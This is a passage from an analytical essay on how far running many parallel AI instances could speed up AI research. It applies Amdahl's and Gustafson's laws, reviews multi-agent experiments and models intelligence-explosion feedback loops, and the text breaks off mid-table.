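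Instances may be able to divide integration as well. They could combine the 200 results in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, finishing in eight rounds. If each merge takes two days, one instance would need just over a year for all 199 merges, but many instances would need only 16 days. The speedup would then be about 3,700. This assumes that the last merges take no longer than the first. A nearly complete system probably needs more testing than two small parts do.

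### Larger projects in the same time

The computer scientist John Gustafson replied to Amdahl in 1988 that people with more computing power usually take on larger problems. Suppose 1,000 instances work for a year and spend 5% of it on serial steps. They do 950 years' worth of work in the other 95%, so one instance would need about 950 years for the same project. The speedup is about 950, rather than the 19.6 that Amdahl's law gives when serial steps are 5% of the work. The two laws are consistent, because the serial steps in this project take 5% of the team's time but are only about 0.005% of the work.

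Gustafson's reply applies to research when the serial steps stay the same length as a project grows. A furnace may need a month to process a batch of materials whether the batch contains ten samples or 1,000. More instances can design more samples and analyse more results, so researchers learn more from each batch.

However, a larger project isn't always proportionally more valuable. If the quality of the samples follows a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical sample and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better, so a hundred times as many samples roughly doubles the improvement. And if better AI needs a fixed list of insights, as premise 1 implies, a larger project is useful only if it completes the list sooner. Gustafson's law suits cases where many fields can each improve AI on their own.

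In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) thinks Gustafson's law describes how AI will exploit existing knowledge better than it describes how AI will explore the frontier. The serial part of Liang's model is human judgement on new questions, which AI that matched human researchers could supply itself. But Liang argues that adding workers cannot shorten the chain of insights that connects one phase of routine work to the next. Liang uses this to explain why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to need five to ten years for a century of biological progress, rather than five to ten months.

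### Waiting for the physical world

Some steps take a long time because something physical has to happen. Typical durations vary enormously:

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Growing a crystal for a laboratory sample | Hours to weeks |
| Standard high-temperature test of whether a chip will last | 1,000 hours, or six weeks |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | Just under two months |
| Making an advanced chip from a finished design | Three to five months |
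| Designing OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, up to the start of manufacturing | Nine months |
| Building the Large Hadron Collider, from approval to first collisions | 15 years |

A chip that uses a new material would have to go through several of these steps in order. Six weeks of testing, nine months of design, four months of manufacturing and two months of training add up to 16.5 months. If unlimited instances could design the chip instantly, the other steps would still take 7.5 months, so one pass would be only 2.2 times as fast. These figures leave out the time to adapt a factory to the material. The collider is an extreme case, since the physics most likely to improve chips needs much smaller equipment.

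Training runs are also serial, because each of their many steps adjusts the model weights that the previous step produced. Trammell calls this the serial depth of an experiment. More computing power lets a developer run more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each one. Developers can often learn from shorter runs on small models instead. At the NanoGPT speedrun's record of 1.43 minutes, a researcher could do more than 50,000 consecutive training runs in the time DeepSeek needed for one.

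In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Karthik Duraisamy applies Amdahl's law to whole disciplines. If AI can speed up 90% of the work in pure mathematics, the field as a whole can speed up at most tenfold. In commercial aviation, where the share may be 30%, the limit is about 1.4-fold, because companies still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and replace fleets. The percentages are guesses, and Duraisamy notes that they could change once AI passes some threshold.

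The estimate for mathematics already looks low. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematics manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical disciplines will accelerate first because automatic checking has removed one of their main bottlenecks. Software research is closer to mathematics in this respect, and chip production is closer to aviation.

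### Simulation, automated laboratories and parallel experiments

An accurate simulation replaces a physical wait with a calculation that a developer can run many times in parallel. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. With a good enough simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once.

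Simulations are especially useful for choosing what to test. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidate compounds and can test 100 a month. Testing them all would take more than eight years. A simulation that reliably picked out the best 100 would cut this to one month, but researchers would still need that month unless they trusted the simulation enough to skip the tests.

Trust in a predictive model usually depends on earlier experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, takes seconds to do what once took a whole PhD, but Duraisamy estimates that its training data took about 100,000 years of PhD-level work to produce. Genewein and colleagues point out that some systems, such as new organisms, are too complex to simulate precisely enough over long periods.

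Automated laboratories mainly remove the gaps between experiments, but they don't speed up a chemical reaction that takes a day. Robots can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, and an owner can build more laboratories. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes laboratories that offer experiments as services, which an AI scientist could order through software.

Researchers can also prepare for every result an experiment might have. Suppose a problem takes 20 experiments of a week each. Each has two possible outcomes, and the outcome determines which experiment comes next. To save time, a laboratory can run all the experiments it might need next and ignore the ones that turn out to be irrelevant:

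| Time | Rounds of experiments | Experiments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 20 | 20 |
| 10 weeks | 10 | 30 |
| 4 weeks | 4 | 124 |
| 2 weeks | 2 | 2,046 |
| 1 week | 1 | 1,048,575 |

Cutting the time from 20 weeks to ten takes only 50% more experiments, but cutting it from two weeks to one takes about 500 times as many. Trammell makes a similar point about trying every possible AI model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored every possible version.

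Good predictions greatly reduce the number of experiments this strategy needs. If instances can predict each outcome with 90% accuracy, the laboratory can run five experiments a week along the most likely path. On average, about four of the five are useful, so the problem takes around five weeks and 25 experiments. More instances help only if they improve the predictions.

### Long lines of thought

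Some thinking may also have to happen in sequence. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares describes a simple model of alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The project needs 1,000 person-years of work, of which 900 are separate five-year pieces and 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

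In this model, 40 researchers finish in 25 years, with four doing the long pieces and the other 36 doing the rest. The speedup is exactly linear up to 40 researchers, but adding more would not shorten the work any further.

Soares thinks that Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry each required one person to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts. He also thinks that fields often develop around slightly wrong ideas, and that a new generation has to learn the old framework before it can see how to replace it. A commenter objected that his examples come from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial, and that engineering is much easier to divide, citing the rapid technological progress of wartime. The two views are compatible if finding the right framework takes a long line of thought, but many people can then apply it.

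AI instances may be able to think much faster than people. Amodei imagines AI researchers working at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would shorten a 25-year line of thought to between three months and 2.5 years. If the same hardware can run either 4,000 instances at human speed or 40 instances at 100 times that speed, then in Soares's model the 4,000 would need 25 years and the 40 would need three months. Running instances faster, rather than running more of them, therefore answers Soares's objection to fast progress.

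Faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments either. If researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for results, thinking infinitely fast would only double the pace. Genewein and colleagues expect that even purely digital researchers will have to wait for larger and larger experiments.

More copies can make a long chain of reasoning more reliable. Liang calculates that if each step is 99% likely to be right, a chain of 100 steps is right only 37% of the time. If ten copies each attempt the whole chain and make independent mistakes, at least one succeeds 99% of the time. With 95% reliability per step, reaching the same 99% takes nearly 800 copies. The method works only if someone can recognise the correct answer, and copies with the same weights may make the same mistakes. The method also takes at least as long as a single successful attempt.

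### Competition for computing power

Even independent fields have to share the same computers. Suppose 1,000 instances, each in its own field, all need an experiment that takes one machine ten days. With 100 machines, the last experiments finish after 100 days. Doubling the number of instances and fields would raise that to 200 days.

Forethought names this as one of two major obstacles to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and each new generation of AI also has to be trained. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per researcher, as its researchers used more AI and had more computing power. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI thinks computing power could limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease.

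Reasoning can also be the slow step. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of AI agents that ran experiments on training a small language model. The time per experiment fell by a factor of 1.52 with two graphics chips instead of one, and by a factor of 2.18 with four. The gains were limited because the agents' reasoning took as long as before. By Amdahl's law, both results imply that reasoning took about 30% of the original time, so extra chips alone could not have made the experiments four times as fast.

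Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies that minimise the cost of research increase their computing power per researcher by σ%. If σ is above 1, companies can replace much of one with the other. If it is below 1, they need both, and a shortage of computing power limits what additional researchers can achieve.

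The value of σ matters a great deal when the number of instances grows quickly. Suppose researchers and computing power start out equally important, and a company adds 1,000 times as many researchers but no computing power. Before any loss from crowding, research effort rises as follows:

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | None |

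The data are 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when wages rose and computing power became much cheaper. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, based on total computing power for research, gives a σ of 2.58. Their second, based on how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, gives −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the first estimate is right, extra instances could replace most of the missing computing power, but if the second is right, they would be useless without more large experiments.

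The results differ because the largest models grew faster than computing power became cheaper, so full-sized experiments became more expensive. Which estimate to use depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size are informative, a company can run 1,000 of them for the price of one full-sized experiment. But unless researchers keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests, the experiments still have to grow with the largest models.

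The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures on research computing for most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This in effect assumes that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research. One alternative way of calculating the price of computing power reduces the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89.

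In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. If research output is proportional to a power of each, these answers imply that the exponent for computing power is about 1.4 times the exponent for staff. That suggests researchers value extra computing power somewhat more than extra colleagues, though these are only opinions about small changes over a short period.

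### Uneven ability

AI may also be much better at some research tasks than at others. Jones models a project with a fixed budget, where machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Cheap instances mean that each dollar spent on machine tasks yields more. The gain in overall progress depends on how many tasks machines can do, how productive the machines are at them, and how strongly the least productive tasks hold back the others.

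Suppose a third of the budget initially goes on machines, equipment and materials, and tasks combine as a harmonic mean (a θ of −1). Machines then become infinitely productive at everything they do. The middle column below follows from Jones's formula. The last column adapts it to the case in which spending more on the remaining tasks doesn't speed them up:

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Pace if extra money speeds up the remaining tasks | Pace if it does not |
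|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 3 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 15 times |

The tasks left after 90% of human tasks are automated originally took one fifteenth of the budget. Making everything else instant speeds up progress 15-fold, as in Amdahl's law. Moving the whole budget to the remaining tasks gives another factor of 15. A company can get this second factor if more people would speed up those tasks, but not if it is waiting for a crystal to grow.

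The gains are smaller if AI can't improve all the machine tasks. If it improves only half of them and takes over no human tasks, the first figure falls from 2.25 to 1.44, because the project still needs telescopes, centrifuges or other equipment. Jones concludes that millions of cheap, genius-level AIs would not make progress ten times as fast if they could do less than about half of human research tasks.

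Computers have improved some tasks enormously without a similar effect on whole fields. Jones points out that a computer takes a minute to do statistical calculations that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up by anything close to that factor. This is good evidence about narrow tools but weaker evidence about AI researchers, which could do many kinds of tasks and help with whichever one was holding the others back.

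OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete tasks without help show how uneven their abilities were in 2026. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*:

| Type of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
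| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

Suppose a project has three tasks that would each take a person a day: launching a training run, monitoring it and writing code to run the finished model. If success on each task is independent of the others, agents complete all three without help only 7% of the time. If people do the tasks the agents fail, and the agents' own work takes no time, the project takes 1.6 days on average instead of three. Agents that monitored perfectly would save only another fifth of a day, while agents that coded perfectly would save another three quarters.

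Between March and October 2026, these success rates rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The argument about many fields also starts from AI that already matches human researchers, which would no longer need people to fill such gaps.

AI will probably still be better at some tasks than others after that point. If it did nine tenths of AI research 100 times as fast as people and only matched them at the rest, research would go about nine times as fast. More instances could speed up the last tenth if they could divide it among themselves. Dividing it would be difficult if the work were mostly judging which experiment to run next, and TechRadar lists research judgement among the things OpenAI's agents still struggle with.

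## What experiments with teams of AI agents show

To measure a speedup directly, researchers have to time one agent and a team on the same work. (An agent here is an instance that uses tools and works through many steps.) Few experiments do this. Many report what a team achieved without timing one agent working alone, and others give every agent or team the same amount of time and compare the quality of the results. Where researchers did compare times, the speedups ranged from about 0.7 times (a slowdown) to about ten times.

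### Separate problems

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists them, including Ehrhart's volume conjecture, about the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes, and a question about lattices that matters for post-quantum cryptography. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten had been open for at least a decade and that OpenAI released versions of the proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

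Ten instances could work on ten such problems without communicating, and nobody would have to combine the results. If the problems took equally long, ten instances would finish ten times as fast as one. The batch is an example of this kind of work, but it doesn't measure the speedup.

Solving any ten problems out of many is also easier than solving ten particular ones. Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's cost figure as less than $2,000 per solved problem, but points out that nobody outside the company knows how many other problems it spent that much on. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company tried other major problems without success, but that it did not spend much on each one and could spend far more. Under premise 1, by contrast, an owner can't skip the insights that turn out to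 be too hard.

Searching for information can also be split effectively among agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and creates other agents to carry out parts of it at the same time. According to Epoch AI, working in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. The system scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's own research test, partly because it used many more tokens.

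Communication can help even when the work is easy to divide. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), according to the newsletter The Agentic Engineer (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in software, while agents working in isolation found 21. If the isolated agents kept finding the same obvious flaws, much of the difference could come from the forum users knowing what others had already found. The comparison is of flaws found, not time taken, so it does not give a speedup.

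### Modular code and documents

A program made of modules resembles a project with many fields, because agents can work on the parts separately but the parts have to function together at the end. Li, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, faulty programs with five bugs in each module. Either one agent repaired the whole program, or several agents repaired different modules at once and a coordinator tested and merged their changes. Both methods fixed every program:

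| Modules | One agent (minutes) | Parallel agents (minutes) | Speedup | Speedup with 1-minute checks | Speedup with 5-minute checks | Input cost relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 9.2 | 4.5 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 0.91 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 15.3 | 4.1 | 3.69 | 2.42 | 1.32 | 2.0 |

The times are partly calculated. Li and colleagues added up the slowest agent's time in each round, assuming that all agents in a round start together.

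As the programs grew, the single agent took much longer, but the parallel agents took only slightly longer. This is what we should expect from the argument about many fields when each new field comes with new instances. But the speedup of 3.7 times was modest. If each of the 32 modules had its own agent, the speedup was only about a ninth of the number of agents.

Slow checks reduce the gain from working in parallel because the parallel method needs more of them. Most of the figures fit a pattern in which the single agent waits for two checks and the parallel agents wait for three. If that pattern holds, the parallel agents' advantage at 32 modules would disappear once each check took about 11 minutes.

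The modules in this test did not interfere with each other. In another test, either of two neighbouring modules could carry out the same step, such as subtracting a discount from a price. Sometimes two agents both added the step, so the program subtracted the discount twice. In the 11 runs where such a conflict arose in the first round, merging every change never produced a working program, while testing the changes and merging only compatible ones always did. These programs had just three modules each, and a single agent also repaired every program. With Haiku, the single agent needed about a quarter of the team's input cost and a third of its time.

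Li and colleagues also proved how much improvement a coordinator can count on keeping. Suppose it draws a line between any two modules whose changes might interfere, then colours the modules so that no two linked ones have the same colour. Changes to modules of one colour can't interfere, so their gains add up. With k colours, accepting the best colour keeps at least 1/k of the total gain from all the changes. (A more complicated version of the method sometimes guarantees slightly more.)

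In research, this makes independence between fields a matter of degree. If 200 fields form a chain in which each can interfere only with its neighbours, two colours are enough, and at least half the gain is safe in every round. If every field can interfere with every other, the coordinator needs 200 colours, and in the worst case 200 instances achieve no more in a round than the best one would have achieved alone.

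In *SquidAgent*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested their system on larger jobs, such as writing a survival game, an online shop or a mathematics reference work. It split nine jobs into 59 subtasks and finished 2.6 times as fast on average as a single Claude Code agent with the same underlying model, at about the same quality. Five of the six other systems tested produced fewer finished words per second than the single agent, though not all six run agents in parallel.

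Lin and colleagues attribute such slowdowns to two kinds of extra work. Each agent has to work out information that the planner already has, and someone has to fix inconsistencies between the agents' results. SquidAgent avoids most of the first kind by starting each agent with a copy of the planner's context. It reduces the second by settling names, formats and interfaces in advance.

SquidAgent also does not always work in parallel. Suppose four subtasks take ten minutes each. Doing them one after another takes 40 minutes, and doing them together takes ten plus the time for coordination, so working in parallel saves time only if coordination takes less than 30 minutes. SquidAgent estimates both totals before each stage, in tokens instead of minutes. When Lin and colleagues made it run every possible stage in parallel, its output per second on four of the jobs fell by 32%. In the mathematics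 reference work, for example, writing four appendices full of cross-references was faster one at a time.

The biggest increase in output per second, more than fourfold, came on a set of compression programs, even though they had to use common data formats. An interface that agents can agree on in advance seems to cause much less delay than cross-references that depend on what other agents write.

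Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, varied the number of agents on the same tasks. The agents operated ordinary desktop programs by clicking and typing, for example to compare prices in several online shops or edit a batch of spreadsheets. A planner divided each task among one, three or five workers. The steps in the table are those on the longest path, which means that steps by different workers at the same time count only once:

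| Workers | Average steps | Speedup | Success rate | Tokens per task (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5 | 1 | 41.2% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 39.0 | 1.55 | 39.2% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 1.82 | 39.2% | 0.73 |

By Amdahl's law, both speedups imply that about 45% of the work was serial, so even unlimited workers could finish it only a little more than twice as fast as one worker. The equivalent λ is about 0.4. The step counts leave out the planner's reasoning, so the real speedup could be smaller.

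These results cover 51 tasks. On the full set of 233, an average of only 2.2 of five workers were busy even when a task's parts were completely independent, partly because the planner waits for the slowest worker before it assigns anything new. Tasks in which several workers edited one document were the hardest, with a success rate of 10%, and took more steps than they did with a single Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent.

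The measured speedup also depends heavily on the baseline. Across all 233 tasks, the team needed about half as many steps as Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone, but slightly more steps than a single agent that used the same model as the workers. That agent often stopped early with a wrong answer, which made it look fast. A speedup means little unless the team and the single agent finish the same work to the same standard.

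### Work that is hard to divide

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The Google-led study covers 260 combinations of model, task and team. It measures success and not time. The table gives the change in success rate relative to a single agent for five of the six sets:

| Tasks | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
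|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% | −2% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, agents could research regulatory filings, news and other sources separately, but in Minecraft each action depends on the one before. One team had one agent look up a recipe, another check the inventory and a third make the object, although only the third agent's work was necessary. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reports the same contrast between parallel and sequential tasks in an earlier version with 180 combinations.

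The losses are poor evidence about adding instances, because every team had the same total budget of steps as the single agent, so each agent in a team had fewer steps. An owner who goes from one instance to ten normally also uses ten times as much computing power. The study instead tested dividing a fixed budget, which clearly made results worse on sequential work.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This finding may matter less for research beyond human level, where a single agent would often fail. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide at best.

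Whether work can be divided may also depend on how people test it. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. At first the work divided easily, because hundreds of tests failed for different reasons and each agent could choose one to fix. An agent claimed a task by creating a text file, which stopped others from taking the same task.

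This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved the problem with a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the selected files. The agents could then find and fix different bugs at the same time. They still had to look separately for pairs of files that worked alone but failed together.

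A better test turned one indivisible problem into many smaller ones, although the project had not changed. Researchers who go beyond human level will have no finished system like GCC to compare with. They could do something similar by putting one new component at a time into an older system that works, provided the new components fit it.

Carlini did not time one agent working alone, so the speedup from using a team is unknown. Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke parts that already worked. This suggests the work became harder to divide as the compiler grew more complete. Research can slow down in a similar way when the separate work is done and the results have to be integrated.

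### Many agents on one research problem

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents from one to 100 on 12 fixed problems. These included writing faster code for AI chips, improving a machine-learning method and putting a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. The agents were copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. They had 12 hours, a program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted.

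When the agents worked separately, 20 of them achieved between 60% and 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Extra attempts add less and less because each has to beat the best so far. Ten teams of ten agents, with a forum shared within each team, scored 27% higher on average than 100 separate agents. On the proof, the best of the 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100, and the best of the ten teams scored 55.

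Larger teams were not always better. On the four problems where Wang and colleagues tested a single team of 100 agents, it scored lower than a single team of 64, and ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Adding a manager to assign the work made the teams of ten perform worse. But in the study by Kim and colleagues, teams with a central coordinator did best at financial analysis, where the parts of the work were easier to identify in advance.

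Most of these results are scores after a fixed time, but one comparison varies the time. On a problem about classifying data, a single agent scored an average of 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared notes scored higher in six hours than the single agent did in 12, so by this measure the speedup was more than twofold. This was mainly because the single agent had almost stopped improving, and the second agent brought a different approach.

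Small teams that have no contact with each other resemble instances working in independent fields, except that all ten teams worked on the same problem and the owner kept only one team's result. The other nine teams made a good result more likely, but did not solve any additional problems.

Better agents sometimes outperformed larger teams. On the proof, a single agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol beat a team of ten Qwen agents that cost as much as one or two GPT-5.6-sol agents. With a larger budget, however, eight of these Qwen teams scored 52, slightly higher than the 48 scored by five GPT-5.6-sol agents for the same price.

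Copies of one model also fail on many of the same problems. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran a model up to eight times on difficult questions that require web searches. A single run found the right answer 27% of the time, and at least one of eight runs found it 59% of the time. If every run had an independent 27% chance on every question, at least one of eight would be right 92% of the time. Some questions were evidently too hard for nearly every copy. But choosing among the eight answers was fairly easy. Another agent that could read all eight runs gave the right answer 56% of the time and added less than 6% to the cost.

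Other experiments divided the research itself. In one run of *AutoScientists*, three teams worked on a small language model's architecture, optimiser and training schedule. Each experiment took five minutes on one chip. The run produced seven improvements in several areas, including the model's starting weights and how fast it learns near the end of training. One of the seven only corrected for random noise in the starting result. The spread suggests that even a small part of AI research contains several directions that agents can explore at once.

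*Athanor* (2026) describes a larger project, in which four agents took 104 hours and about $12,000 to turn a partly trained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, into one that scored 67.3 on a set of six tasks. The version its developer had released scored 66.5. The agents combined known methods and fixed problems they found in their own measurements. The argument depends partly on agents being able to integrate existing ideas, but a project beyond human level would also have to find new ones.

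Physical research can also speed up if the equipment grows with the number of agents. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had its own robot and tested its own idea for training it. Agents copied or merged each other's successful methods through shared code. Adding pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable method, whereas adding only agents would have left them queuing for robots.

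### From agent tasks to AI research

These experiments probably understate some of the gains from teams on larger projects. In the repair test by Li and colleagues, coordination cancelled the whole benefit of a team when one agent could finish in 2.4 minutes, but not when it needed 15 minutes. If each agent had a month of separate work, an hour of planning would hardly matter. Many of the models were also small or a generation or more old, and developers may train newer ones to work in teams. Better coordination could help with communication overhead, as *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found for agents building websites together.

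Fast checking has the opposite effect. Almost all the tasks were digital, and a computer can test a repaired program in seconds. If an 11-minute check can cancel the advantage of dividing a 15-minute job, a six-week reliability test for a chip could cancel the advantage of dividing a much longer project. The loss depends on how long a check takes compared with the work between checks, so teams gain most when they can do a lot of work before they need a result.

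None of the experiments required combining new insights from several sciences in one system. The mathematical results were new but separate from one another. The compiler and the trained model combined many parts, but relied mostly on known methods. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that separate tasks can be divided well among agents than that research beyond human level will consist of such tasks.

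### Varying the number of agents on a fixed problem

A direct test would be to give one research problem to teams of different sizes and measure how long each takes to reach the same result. The NanoGPT speedrun would suit this test because it has a clear goal and automatic scoring. Agents can already work on it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect for faster NanoGPT training.

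Suppose every team starts with the 45-minute program and has to reduce its training time to 7.8 minutes, as people did in the first ten records. If one agent takes 32 days, 16 agents take four and 64 agents take two, the speedups over one agent are 8 and 16. λ is then 0.75 between one and 16 agents but 0.5 between 16 and 64, which would show how quickly crowding sets in. Researchers would have to repeat each test several times, since one team may be lucky.

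They would also need to run the test twice, once with the same number of chips for every agent and once with the same total for every team. If 16 agents took four days with 16 times as many chips but eight days with no extra chips, half of the speedup would depend on the extra computing power. The winning programs are also public, so a model may reproduce them from its training data. Using a new dataset and a different kind of model would reduce this problem.

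A further version could test the argument about many fields. One group of 16 agents would be allowed to change only the optimiser, and a second group of 16 could also change the architecture, the data and the low-level code. If these were four equal and independent fields and λ were 0.5, the earlier formula predicts a speedup of 4 for the first group and 8 for the second, each relative to one agent with the same freedom. All four areas are still software, and an experiment that included materials science would need laboratory equipment for every agent. Otherwise it would mostly measure how long the agents wait to use the equipment.

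## What happens as the number of instances keeps growing

Instances that work on better AI also increase their own number. If they halve the computing power AI needs, the same computers can run twice as many of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, at running costs like today's, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, they expect that workforce to grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

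Progress accelerates only if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The parallelisation exponent, λ, affects whether this happens because it determines how much each increase in the number of instances speeds up research.

### The feedback loop

Dividing both sides of the earlier research equation by the level of technology, A, gives the percentage growth rate:

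growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, measured so that doubling A doubles the number of instances the same computers can run. The growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ/A^β, where R is research effort and dividing by A^β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If instances do all the research, R is proportional to A. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth then accelerates if λ is greater than β.

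Experiments make this harder, because they use computing power that better software doesn't supply. In the model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, research effort is proportional to labour to the power α, where α is 0.5, and computing power stays fixed. Whether growth accelerates then depends on

r = λα / β

This return parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research labour so far doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of software takes as long as the one before. Successive doublings take less time if r is above 1 and more time if it is below 1.

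The model's median values are λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. The table below varies λ and holds α and β fixed. It assumes that the first doubling takes 11 days, which is roughly the model's median case, where software doubled every three months before full automation made research eight times as fast.

| λ | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 20 doublings (a millionfold gain) |
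|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.5% longer | 312 days |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | The same | 220 days |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.4% shorter | 161 days |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 8.3% shorter | 109 days |
| 1 | 2.0 | 16% shorter | 67 days |

Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.6 moves r across the threshold, but it only halves the time needed for a millionfold gain. The threshold matters more in the long run. Progress keeps slowing down if r is 0.8, whereas if r is 1.2 the equation predicts infinitely many doublings within 323 days, so it must stop being accurate before then.

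Past data mostly show the ratio of λ to β, so a higher λ for human researchers would imply a higher β and leave r unchanged. A different λ changes r only if AI instances divide work better or worse than people did. If λ was 0.6 for people but is 0.45 for copies that all make the same mistakes, r falls from 1.2 to 0.9. If better coordination between copies raises λ to 0.75, r rises to 1.5.

### Estimates of r

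The estimate of 1.2 starts from computer vision. Each time the number of researchers in that area doubled, the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* then adjusts this figure five times:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
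| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Several of these adjustments are large, and all of them involve guesswork. Some raise the estimate and others lower it, and the result happens to be near 1, where a small change in any of them can reverse the conclusion. The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% probability that progress accelerates at first.

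The acceleration would be temporary. In the model, r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero when software can't improve any further. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. The model still gives a probability of about 60% that better software alone would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, in one year, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten years' worth.

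Other estimates of r come from different areas of AI. Tadepalli compares several of them, including two by Ho and Whitfill (2025):

| Estimate | Area | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
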